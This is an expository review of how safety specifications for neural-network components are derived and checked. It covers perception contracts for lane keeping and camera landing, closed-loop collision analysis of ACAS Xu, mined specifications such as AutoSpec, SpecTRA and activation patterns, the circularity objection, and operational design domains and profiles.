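The weakest assumption describes every perception component that would be safe, without regard to the errors that any existing network makes. A perception contract takes those errors into account. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network may return there. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) define it by two conditions:

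- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) it receives.

If both conditions hold and the contract covers every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), a forerunner of this work, describes two useless extremes for M. One is the network itself, which is perfectly precise but no easier to understand or prove safe. The other contains every possible estimate, which makes it easy to understand but useless for proving safety.

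In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) search for a contract between these extremes. They start with a control system already proved safe under perfect perception, using an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. For a car keeping to its lane, the invariant allows larger perception errors in the middle of the lane than at the edge. The method also takes as input the network and a finite set of images with known true positions. A learning algorithm proposes a contract, written as a decision tree, that permits every estimate the network made on these images. A verifier then looks for an estimate that the contract permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner uses this counterexample to propose a new tree, and the two steps repeat until the verifier finds none.

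Astorga and colleagues tested the method on an electric vehicle that follows lanes and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. They report that the contracts also captured safe perception with high precision on images from test runs outside the original set. They say nobody can prove that the network satisfies its contract, because no formula connects images to true positions, so this half of the argument depends on testing.

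Li and colleagues extended the method to find the conditions in which the system is safe, and tried it on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the runway and must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the touchdown point. The test uses the real perception code and varies two features of the environment, the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun.

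The algorithm samples states and lighting conditions, runs the perception software, and fits M(x) so that it contains a chosen share of the estimates. A standard statistical bound gives the number of samples n needed for the measured share to overstate the true share by at most ε, except with probability δ:

n = −ln(δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this comes to about 34,500, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. The algorithm then computes all the positions the aircraft could reach under the contract. If some lie outside the corridor, it removes lighting conditions in which perception is poor, divides the starting region into smaller parts, and tries again. If all the positions reachable at some moment lie outside the corridor, it returns the case as a counterexample.

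After 12 rounds it had found a set of lighting conditions under which the landing was provably safe, given the contract. Some of the excluded conditions would be hard to predict from general knowledge of cameras. Perception failed at nearly normal brightness when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the runway markings. It worked well at the same angles in dimmer surroundings, because the sun made up for the missing light. The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings under permitted conditions, but left it in eight of ten under excluded conditions.

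The guarantee is weaker than "provably" suggests. The proof requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but Li and colleagues set a target of only 90%, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates lay within it. For a second system, a racing drone with less stable perception, they lowered the target to 70%. One of the 30 landings left the region computed in the proof, although it stayed inside the corridor. Thirty landings without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, which is too high for an aircraft. The measured share applies only if states and lighting in real use follow the same distribution as the samples, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

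More recent work uses contracts for other purposes. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to converge to its intended path, which is stronger than requiring it to avoid danger. It replaces the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that must keep shrinking even with the errors the contract permits, and uses the result to find the range of conditions in which the system remains stable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract while the system is running. It works backwards from an estimate to the true states that could have produced it, and applies a risk heuristic to them. This makes the contract useful even when the network's estimates can't be trusted, but the method still depends on how well the contract describes the network's errors.

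### Collisions with perfect sensors

ACAS Xu has no camera and only a handful of numerical inputs, so researchers could write specifications for its networks directly, without having to describe images. The ten well-known specifications each concern a single output at a single moment. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied whether the aircraft avoid each other by analysing 45 networks in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion. They made the favourable assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every instruction at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

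Bak and Tran counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid and divides the unsafe states into about 1.27 million groups. It then works backwards from each group, one second at a time, to check whether the aircraft could have reached it from a normal start, outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres). Rounding changes the system slightly, so they replayed the dangerous paths on the original networks.

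The first collision usually happened within a minute. In one case, the network commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it, and the network steered it back into the other's path. A third collision happened a few seconds after the turn command suddenly reversed. The reversal came as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to the network.

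Random simulation would probably have missed many of these. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at equal altitude, but only 0.07 per batch when they were converging vertically. A few failures in a million encounters may be acceptable if a collision-avoidance system only has to reduce the overall risk. This is a reasonable defence of the case where the aircraft might have collided anyway, but a poor one of the case where the network caused the collision.

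Bak and Tran found collisions that show this system was unsafe even in ideal conditions, but they did not test the ten properties, so they do not show that networks which passed all ten led to collisions. They argue more broadly that no proof about single outputs can establish that the system is safe. A rule that the network must command a turn when another aircraft approaches leaves out how fast either aircraft is flying and what the network will advise a second later. In the first collision, the network did command a turn. Bak and Tran suggest a longer operating range as one possible repair, so the fault lay partly in the design around the network, where a specification for the network alone would not reveal it.

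Component properties can still be useful despite this result. The rules for TaxiNet are component properties, and Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that they imply the safety requirement, so a network that met them would keep the modelled aircraft on the taxiway. The ten ACAS Xu properties came without such a proof.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower range of conditions: in the rounded version of the system, no collision is possible if the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. A manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product for the proof to apply. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system. The safety claim therefore depends partly on the speed limit, which is not a property of the networks.

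### What the route needs

Each of these derivations is only as good as its model of the surroundings. Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out pilots who turn unexpectedly. The landing contract covers brightness and the angle of the sun, but not a dirty lens. A simple model is still very useful for finding faults, because a system that fails even in ideal conditions needs repair. Showing that a system is safe requires much stronger evidence that the model includes everything that matters.

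The route also finds only hazards that someone thought of. Formal analysis can find unexpected causes of those hazards. Few people would have listed the jump from −180 to 180 degrees as a cause of collisions, but the search found it because Bak and Tran had already defined what a collision was. If nobody lists passenger injuries from a violent turn as a loss, a search for collisions will never find them.

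Language models can help analysts write longer lists of hazards, and safety researchers have tried them on STPA since 2023. STPA suits them fairly well because its fixed questions about each command give a model something definite to answer. An analyst still has to check every suggestion against the actual design, since a plausible hazard may involve a part that the car doesn't have. The number of suggestions is weak evidence that the list is complete. A better test would be to run the model on designs whose accidents are known but absent from its training data, and count how many of those accidents its suggestions cover.

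The property is hardest to derive when a model has open-ended uses. TaxiNet's output goes to one controller with three possible commands, so Păsăreanu and colleagues could work out the consequences of every error. Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models trained in advance on labelled examples. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed controller. Its users may ask for a recipe, a contract or advice about chest pain, and an analyst can't trace what each of them will do with the answer. The analysis becomes possible if a clinic uses the same language model only to sort incoming messages by urgency. The main hazard is then that an urgent message waits too long, and the clinic can work out how long is too long from its staffing and the conditions it treats.

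## Can specifications be learned from data, existing algorithms or the trained network?

Researchers have also tried to get specifications from records of behaviour, using programs that find regularities and express them as formulas. Computer scientists developed this method, called specification mining, for ordinary systems before applying it to neural networks. Li (2013) explains in *Specification Mining* that the method is useful because people find it extremely difficult to write a complete set of good formal specifications by hand. Unlike hazard analysis, which starts from accidents that people want to prevent, mining starts from past behaviour. It needs less expert time, but it can't by itself show which regularities are desirable.

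For neural networks, the records come from labelled data, from older programs that do the same job, or from the trained network itself.

### Boxes fitted to labelled data

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, generate specifications from a dataset that pairs inputs with correct outputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree on the data. A decision tree sorts inputs by asking yes-or-no questions about one number at a time, and the training picks the questions that best separate the labels.
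2. Follow each path through the tree to its end, or leaf. The answers along the path set upper and lower limits on some of the inputs, so together they describe a box.
3. Attach an output to the box. If the outputs are categories, this is the most common label in the box. If they are quantities, it is the range within one standard deviation of the average.
4. Discard boxes whose output range is too wide to constrain a model. In the experiments, the limit was 20% of the full range.

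Each box gives a specification of the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), which existing verifiers can read.

Jin and colleagues score a set of boxes on data that the tree has not seen. A data point is a true positive (TP) if it lies in a box and its label matches, a false positive (FP) if it lies in a box and its label doesn't match, and a false negative (FN) if it lies in no box. The two main scores are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

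recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The F1 score combines them into one number, their harmonic mean.

They could compare the method with human-written rules on one task, predicting the upload speed at a mobile base station from the four previous measurements. Under those rules, if the four speeds rise or fall steadily, the next one should continue the trend, and if they are stable, it should stay the same. The comparison also included two simpler algorithms, a grid that cuts each input's range into ten equal parts and a clustering method that draws boxes around groups of nearby points.

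| Origin of the specifications | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rules | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| Clustering | 69.6% | 99.9% | 82.1% |
| AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |

AutoSpec's F1 score is more than 50% higher than that of the human rules, but the plain grid's is higher still. The grid becomes impractical when there are more inputs. Jin and colleagues also tested intrusion detection from 78 measurements of network traffic. A grid would need 10⁷⁸ cells for this task, and they stopped the grid method after six hours. AutoSpec reached 99.96% precision and 100% recall. On a third task, recognising a radio transmitter's beam from 4,096 signal values, AutoSpec's precision fell to 43.2%.

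The high recall is less impressive than it looks because a decision tree assigns every possible input to a leaf, so its boxes cover the whole input space except where the width limit removes one. The outermost boxes are unbounded, so they include inputs unlike anything in the data. The human rules cover only steady trends, where the experts had firm expectations, and leaving the rest open lowers their F1 score. For certification, though, it is often better to leave an input without a requirement than to impose a wrong one.

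Precision matters more because a false positive means the correct answer violates the specification. A network that predicted every upload speed perfectly would violate AutoSpec's specifications on 28% of the test points in AutoSpec's boxes, compared with 10% for the human rules. A developer can't require a product to meet specifications that a perfect product would fail, even if they describe the data well on average.

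### A guarantee that a useless box can earn

Jin and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to each box. They count the data points that lie in the box and have the wrong label, divide by the number N of all data points, and subtract the result from 1 to get a measured accuracy. The true accuracy is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

measured accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

This is the same bound used to calculate the number of samples for the landing aircraft, but solved for the error. With 50,000 data points and δ = 5%, the subtracted term is about 0.55 percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 97% guarantees at least 96.45%.

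Measuring a box's accuracy over all the data points makes a bad box look good, because every point outside the box counts as correct. Suppose a box contains 50 of the 50,000 points, or 0.1%, and its label is wrong for all 50. Its measured accuracy is 99.9%, and its guaranteed accuracy is about 99.35%. A user of the box needs to know how often its label is right for inputs inside it. With only 50 points, the same formula subtracts 17 percentage points, so even a box whose label was right for all 50 would have a guaranteed accuracy of just 83%.

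The experiments show the same problem. Jin and colleagues check the guarantees by remeasuring each box's accuracy on fresh data, and report the share of boxes that stay above the guaranteed level. In the radio task, AutoSpec's boxes had the wrong label for 57% of the test points, yet every box passed this check. On the same task, the clustering method had a precision of 38%, and 99.6% of its boxes passed.

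The formula also assumes that somebody chose the box before looking at the data. AutoSpec fits its boxes to the data and then measures their accuracy on the same data, which overstates their accuracy. An easy fix is to fit the boxes to one part of the data and certify them on another. A claim about all the boxes together would also need a smaller δ, because the guarantee applies to one box at a time. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and δ is 5%, up to 50 of the guarantees could be false on average.

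With these repairs, the guarantee would be sound but much weaker for small boxes, and it would still only concern agreement with the labels. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noise or bias in the data can produce wrong specifications, and that the guarantee may not hold if real inputs differ from the dataset.

In *Data-Driven Discovery of Design Specifications (Student Abstract)*, Chen, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) propose creating specifications from data for the same reason as Jin and colleagues: application-specific criteria are cumbersome to collect. They want to prove that a model behaves safely while keeping the model's false positives as low as possible. It makes sense to pursue these goals together, since a model that flagged every input as dangerous would be safe but useless.

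### Specifications from the programs that networks replace

Neural networks in computer systems often replace hand-written programs that engineers have used for years. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) treat these older programs as a stand-in for correct behaviour. The main example for their method, SpecTRA, is video streaming. A video player downloads a film in four-second chunks and chooses one of six bit rates for each, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bit rate gives a better picture, but the video stalls if the next chunk arrives too late.

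Pensieve is a neural network that makes this choice. SpecTRA derives specifications for it from two hand-written programs, a buffer-based algorithm and one that uses model predictive control:

1. Run both programs under recorded network conditions and log their inputs and choices.
2. Divide the range of each input into 100 equal parts, which splits the input space into small cells.
3. Keep the cells in which both programs made enough choices.
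4. For each of these cells, list every bit rate that either program chose. Discard the cell if the list contains all six.
5. Group cells that lie close together and whose lists fit within the same small set of bit rates. Draw the smallest box around each group and permit every bit rate on the group's lists.

This takes less than 30 seconds and needs only the programs' logs, not their source code. It produced 30 specifications, which an engineer can read and disagree with. One permits only the two lowest bit rates when the player has 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and the last three chunks were slow to download. Another forbids the lowest bit rate when the reserve is 11 to 12 seconds and downloads take a moderate time.

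The boxes also cover situations that occur in practice. On test data, they contained 96% of the situations the buffer-based program met and 59% of those the other program met. Expert-written specifications for the same task covered 1% and 7%, although Chaudhary and colleagues had to adapt them because the originals described behaviour over time. The specifications for these networks in the 2023 verification competition covered none of the logged situations.

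When the two programs disagree, SpecTRA permits both choices, so if one picks 300 kbps and the other 4,300 kbps, a network may pick either. This avoids failing a network that agrees with only one of the trusted programs, but each added program weakens the specifications. Partly for this reason, Chaudhary and colleagues used only two programs per task.

The result is weak even with two. All 30 specifications permit 750 kbps, so the set is vacuous, since a useless player that requested 750 kbps for every chunk, however good the connection, would meet all of them. The study's second task is congestion control, in which a neural network decides how much to raise or lower the rate at which a computer sends data. Here SpecTRA produced a single specification, which forbids only leaving the rate unchanged. A neural network that changed the rate at random would almost always comply.

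The specifications are also sometimes too strict for the programs they came from. The program that uses model predictive control breaks at least one specification in 13% of the test situations they cover, and the two congestion-control programs break theirs in about a fifth. One likely reason is that the smallest box around a group of cells also contains cells that were not in the group. So when the network violates a specification, it may still be doing what the trusted programs do.

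Developers adopt networks like Pensieve because they perform better on average than the old programs, so a rule to imitate those programs could forbid the choices that make the network better. Chaudhary and colleagues concede this and describe their specifications as guidance, not strict requirements. They say a network should copy some of the old behaviour and avoid the rest, but the logs don't show which behaviour to copy.

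A verifier found violations of 20, 22 and 28 of the 30 specifications for the small, medium and large versions of Pensieve. Yet on test data, all three versions satisfied the specifications in 97% to 99% of the situations covered. The results differ because a single violating input, however rare, is enough for the verifier to report a violation. The specifications limit only four of the network's inputs, and the verifier can combine these with any values of the others that appeared in the logs, including combinations that may never occur.

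Individual violations are more informative to an engineer than these totals. In one, the player had only one chunk of video buffered and the previous download had been slow, yet the large version of Pensieve requested the highest bit rate, where the buffer-based program would have chosen the lowest. Pensieve's choice is clearly a mistake, since the video would probably stall. In another, the player had plenty of video buffered and only the last download had been slow, but the network requested the lowest bit rate. That is overcautious, and whether it counts as a fault depends on how much viewers mind a poor picture.

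### Patterns of active neurons

Mining specifications from the trained network began as an attempt to cover more of the input space. Local robustness certificates cover small boxes around individual images, and these boxes rarely contain new images. In MNIST, any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Certifying every training image at that radius would therefore certify none of the test images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) instead describes sets of inputs by the neurons they activate.

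In the networks they study, each neuron outputs either zero (off) or a positive number (on). A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. To mine the pattern for the digit 1, Geng and colleagues run the network on all training images labelled 1. A neuron joins the "on" list if it is on for at least a share δ of these images, and the "off" list if it is on for at most 1 − δ. A verifier then tries to prove:

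for all x: x follows the pattern for label c ⇒ f gives x the label c

This specification covers every input that follows the pattern, including inputs far from any training image. It has no reference image or radius.

Lowering δ adds neurons to the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. With δ at 100%, the pattern for the digit 0 fits 967 of the 980 test images of a 0, but also 20 images of other digits. At 99% it fits 775 zeros and one image of another digit, and at 90% it fits 111 zeros and no other digits. The verifier proved the specification for the digit 1 with δ at 99%, and that pattern fits 84% of the test images of a 1.

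Many of the listed neurons turn out to be unnecessary. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for patterns from which no further neuron can go without losing the proof. Their simplest algorithm frees one neuron at a time and asks the verifier whether the proof still holds. If it does, the neuron stays free, and if not, it goes back on its list. These are the results for three digits:

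| Digit | Neurons listed, before and after | Test images covered, before and after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% | 10⁸ times |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% | 10⁶ times |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% | 10⁹ times |

The algorithm calls the verifier once per neuron, so the digit 0 took 751 calls. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons, needed only 33 calls and reached 93% coverage. A third algorithm compares the pattern with the neurons that adversarial examples activate. It keeps the neurons that differ, since these might be the ones that exclude the adversarial examples.

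The volume figures are rough because calculating the exact volume is infeasible. The study instead starts at a central training image, changes one input at a time until the image no longer follows the pattern, and multiplies the distances. The coverage of test images is better evidence because it counts images that people care about.

ACAS Xu has few enough inputs for a more direct comparison. Geng and colleagues examined the region of head-on encounters where the right advice is a weak left turn. Small boxes around three reference points covered 4.2% of this region. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 10.6%, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.4%, and freeing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.4%. That is nearly eight times the coverage of the boxes, but about two thirds of the region still has no guarantee.

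Patterns also cover more in part because they exclude the difficult inputs. In the 2022 study, Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which a slightly altered version was known to fool the network, and restricted the verifier to altered versions that follow the pattern. With this restriction and δ at 99%, the verifier proved six of the seven robust up to a radius of 0.3, six times the competition's largest radius. The altered images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can use them, but the new specification leaves them out because they don't follow the pattern.

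The gains are smaller on colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, no pattern exists with δ at 100%, because no neuron behaves the same way for every training image of a class. With δ at 90% and a radius of 0.12, the verifier proved three of seven images robust. For each image, the proof rules out only one of the nine wrong labels.

In the 2024 study, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier too large for the verifier, and generated adversarial images with two standard attacks. None of these images followed the pattern for the correct class, which suggests that patterns could help detect adversarial images. But the attacks were designed only to cause a wrong label, and an attacker who knew about the patterns would also try to make the images follow them.

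### Rules from one layer of the network

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that mines more detailed rules. Like AutoSpec, it trains a decision tree, but the tree splits on the neurons in one layer of the network, usually near the output, instead of on the inputs. The user supplies the network, a dataset and a condition on the output, such as "the label is 5". Each leaf whose examples all meet the condition becomes a rule of the form "if these neurons have these values, the output meets the condition".

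The rules vary greatly in quality. For a network that reads handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 5 had 100% precision and 78% recall on test images. A rule for the digit 2 had 95% precision and 18% recall, although it had been right about every training image. The tool can also use the dataset's labels to learn rules that predict when the network is wrong. One such rule was right in 80% of the cases it flagged and caught 30% of the errors.

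Prophecy can pass a rule to a verifier, but a report that the rule was proved means little unless it also states for which region. The tool first tries to prove the rule for a box around all the training inputs that support it. If this fails, it fixes the neurons in the layer to their values from one example. If that fails too, it fixes the input itself to that example. This last attempt always succeeds, because it only repeats what running the network once on that input would show.

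Gopinath and colleagues call the rules "likely specifications". Since the first version in 2019, people have used them to repair networks, measure how thoroughly tests cover a network's behaviour, monitor networks in operation and counter poisoned training data. The 2025 version adds an application to a model that handles both images and text.

### The circularity objection

A specification that comes from a model or its training data may repeat the mistakes that certification is supposed to catch. The argument has four premises:

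1. A certificate is evidence of good behaviour only if the specification describes good behaviour.
2. A mined specification describes what its source did, whether the source is a set of labels, a program or a network.
3. Realistic sources contain mistakes, and a mining algorithm treats a regular mistake like any other regularity.
4. The model under test often shares these mistakes, because it learned from the same data or is itself the source.

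A model can therefore pass by repeating the mistakes in the source, and a better model can fail by avoiding them. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to reject nearly everyone from one district. A decision tree trained on their decisions will probably contain a box for that district with the output "reject". If that box becomes a specification, a network trained on the same decisions will tend to meet it, and a network that bases its decisions on income and debts will violate it.

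Jin and colleagues reply to the second premise that experts also form their rules by watching how systems behave, so human specifications come from data too, and that experts make mistakes. This is partly true, and the human rules for upload speeds were wrong for 10% of the points they covered. But experts also know what a system is for and how it works, so an engineer can forbid a collision that has never happened, which a decision tree can't learn to do from data that contains no such accident.

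They also suggest keeping only specifications that have a high probability of being correct by their own metrics. This removes rules that fit random noise, but it would not remove the rule about the bank's district. The held-out decisions contain the same prejudice as the rest, so the rule would score very well on them.

The strength of the fourth premise depends on the source. It is weak for SpecTRA because Pensieve learned by trial and error to maximise viewing quality, not by copying the two old programs, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. For labelled data, the premise holds for errors in the labels but not for errors the network makes despite correct labels, which AutoSpec can catch.

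When the specification is an activation pattern mined from the network, the verifier proves that every input that follows the pattern for a label gets that label, even if the label is wrong for that input. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 but is labelled 7 in the dataset. They point out that such images look ambiguous to people too, so the dataset's label may be wrong, but the proof would be just as valid if the network were wrong. In the 2024 study, they also mined patterns from a breast tumour classifier that is wrong in 4.4% of test cases. If a patient's data follow the pattern for the wrong diagnosis, the classifier is certain to give that diagnosis.

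### Which uses survive the objection

The objection rules out certifying a model against a mined specification alone. It is much weaker when a person judges the value of the specification, or when nobody claims that the specification describes correct behaviour.

**Drafts for experts to review.** An expert who rejects the "district" rule removes the circularity by bringing in judgement from outside the data. This works if the expert can understand the draft. SpecTRA's 30 rules for video concern four numbers, and an engineer could review them in an afternoon. AutoSpec's tree for the radio task may apply up to 70 tests to 4,096 signal values before reaching a leaf. Jin and colleagues report that experts could not write specifications for this task, and reviewing them would hardly be easier. A minimal pattern for the digit 0 lists 480 neurons, and Geng and colleagues leave the problem of making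 patterns readable for future work.

A developer who updates a model often wants to know whether its behaviour has changed, regardless of whether that behaviour is correct. Specifications mined from the old version's inputs and outputs are suitable for this regression check. Any mistakes they inherit do no harm, because the check only tests whether the two versions agree. Activation patterns are unsuitable because they refer to individual neurons, which may respond to something else after retraining. Chaudhary and colleagues mention a similar advantage of their own specifications, which can apply to networks other than the one under test.

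Mined specifications can help find anomalies, because a violation shows that the model and the source of the specification disagree, and a person can then decide which is wrong. For example, Pensieve requested the highest bit rate when its reserve was almost empty. Jin and colleagues checked a small network against AutoSpec's boxes and found that it predicted a steep fall in upload speed after a steady rise. They recognised this as an error because it contradicts the trend, but the experts' rules already covered such contradictions. Mining is more valuable where it finds errors that those rules would have missed.

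A deployed system can monitor whether each new input follows a known pattern and request help if it doesn't. This is useful if the network misclassifies unfamiliar inputs more often than familiar ones, which developers can measure. It doesn't protect against mistakes on familiar inputs.

Language models can also draft specifications without records of the system's behaviour. Wen and colleagues (2024) combined language models with static analysis and a program verifier to write specifications for ordinary programs. The verifier can reject a draft that the program violates, but passing shows only that the draft agrees with the program. For a neural network, a language model could work from manuals, standards and a description of the task. Its mistakes would then be less likely to coincide with those in the training data, so the fourth premise would be weaker than for AutoSpec.

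A problem with using a language model to draft specifications is that it may repeat conventions from the research literature in its training data. If asked for a robustness specification for an image classifier, it could easily produce the customary radius of 8/255 along with a plausible reason for it.

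## Over which inputs should the property hold?

A requirement such as "the label must not change" can apply to a few small regions or to every input a system will ever receive, so somebody has to choose the input range separately from the property. Small regions around known examples leave out almost all possible inputs. A box that lets each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit change by up to 0.05 in either direction fills at most 0.1⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, and boxes around all 60,000 training images fill less than 10⁻⁷⁷⁹ of it. This fraction overstates the problem, because most of the remaining space is noise that no camera would record. But Geng and colleagues showed, in their work on activation patterns, that the boxes also miss every test image.

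The set of all possible inputs is also a poor choice. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) analysed a driving network developed by Audi and found that a verifier always returns counterexamples if every pixel may take any value. Some were images without texture, which experts rejected because nothing like them appears on a road. A useful range lies between these extremes and contains the inputs that the system will receive. For camera images, engineers can only approximate this set.

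### Operating conditions written as ranges

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. Carmakers developed the idea for automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has adapted it to machine learning components in aircraft.

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera in an aircraft's nose. The paper describes the landing with six numbers, each with an allowed range. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres) from its aiming point on the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centre-line, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. The other three numbers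 are the direction the nose points and the aircraft's pitch and roll.

The network receives pixels, so each condition needs a translation into properties of the image:

| Condition | Translation | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Size and position of the runway in the image | Very little, if the engineers know the camera's focal length |
| Angle | Position and tilt of the runway in the image | Which angles occur together |
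| Light | Brightness | Glare, shadows and the direction of the sun |
| Weather | Contrast and brightness | Drops on the lens, reflections on a wet runway, and mist that thickens with distance |

Distance is easy to translate into a condition on images, because geometry determines where the corners of the runway appear. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 17 degrees of the camera's view from 150 metres away and just under half a degree from 5.6 kilometres. Weather is much harder to translate. Cappi and colleagues suggest describing it by contrast and brightness, and say that engineers must justify doing so. But mist fades distant objects more than near ones. If visibility is 5 kilometres, an object 500 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast, and one 3 kilometres away keeps about 17%. A specification that scales the contrast of the whole image equally leaves out images faded unevenly like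 this, and includes evenly faded ones that mist never produces.

A list of ranges also doesn't show how conditions depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on the weather and visibility. Separate ranges allow every combination of extremes, including some that never occur. Cappi and colleagues recommend adding scenarios from observed traffic, such as an aircraft pointing into a crosswind on approach.

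The tools available to the engineers can also narrow the range. Cappi and colleagues first limited their range to images with one fully visible runway, because a detector would struggle to choose between parallel runways. They then limited it to clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, which generated their training images, could not simulate bad weather. They could lift the second limit after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator. Such limits are legitimate if the aircraft switches the system off outside them. Otherwise, the certificate covers only the weather the software could simulate, and pilots may need help in other conditions.

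Hazard analysis can help engineers decide which conditions to list. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from a dangerous event and uses a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the event down into its causes, to find measurable conditions that contribute to it. This gives a reason to include, for instance, the angle of the sun but not the air temperature. It doesn't solve the translation problem, however. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the boundaries engineers set for the whole system don't always match the boundaries in the data that matter to the model. The range is even harder to define for language models, because text has no brightness or distance to measure.

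### A range fitted to recorded conditions

Christensen and colleagues derive the operating range from records of past operation instead of asking experts to list it. Each recorded situation is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as speed and altitude. A new situation x gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded point i, and the method combines these scores:

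α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6 and the rest contribute nothing, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The situation is in the range if its total reaches a cut-off. Christensen and colleagues used held-back records to set the cut-off so that it would wrongly exclude at most 10% of new situations that resemble the old ones.

The method was tested on two early versions of aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose intended input range was already known. Over 99% of the test points it accepted lay inside that range, compared with 79% and 74% if it had accepted every point. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the range for one system and 46% for the other. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the range.

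The method is much better than simple shapes at excluding gaps in the data. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the records, the smallest convex shape around the remaining points included 55% of the test points from the missing region. Their method included 4%, and about 0.5% once they supplied the removed points as examples to exclude.

They state that a range fitted this way shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The range includes dangerous conditions if pilots often flew in them, and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. The method is therefore a good check on a list written by experts, who can ask why a listed condition never appears in the records or why a frequent one is missing from the list.

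### How often each input occurs

An operational profile adds an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Unlike a proof over a range, a claim about the probability of failure depends on this estimate:

failure probability = sum over all kinds of input of (share of inputs × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a camera system has these figures:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution |
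|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Dusk | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |

The total failure probability is 0.37%, and fog causes more than half of it. If a customer installs the same system where fog makes up 10% of inputs and clear days 82%, the probability rises to 1.16%. Cappi and colleagues make the same point about airports, since the weather in Toulouse and Montreal follows different distributions.

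Zhao and colleagues (2021) apply this calculation to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each cell and how often real inputs fall there, and combine the two into a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. Local robustness results can then support a claim about the whole application, which a list of certified images doesn't provide. They demonstrated the method on simplified cases and acknowledge that it is hard to scale up and that correctly labelled data are scarce.

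The profile is hard to estimate for the inputs that matter most. In a random sample of 1,000 images from the camera above, about 20 would show fog. Even if the model got all 20 right, its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Engineers can collect extra fog images to measure that failure rate, but they still need independent data on how common fog is.

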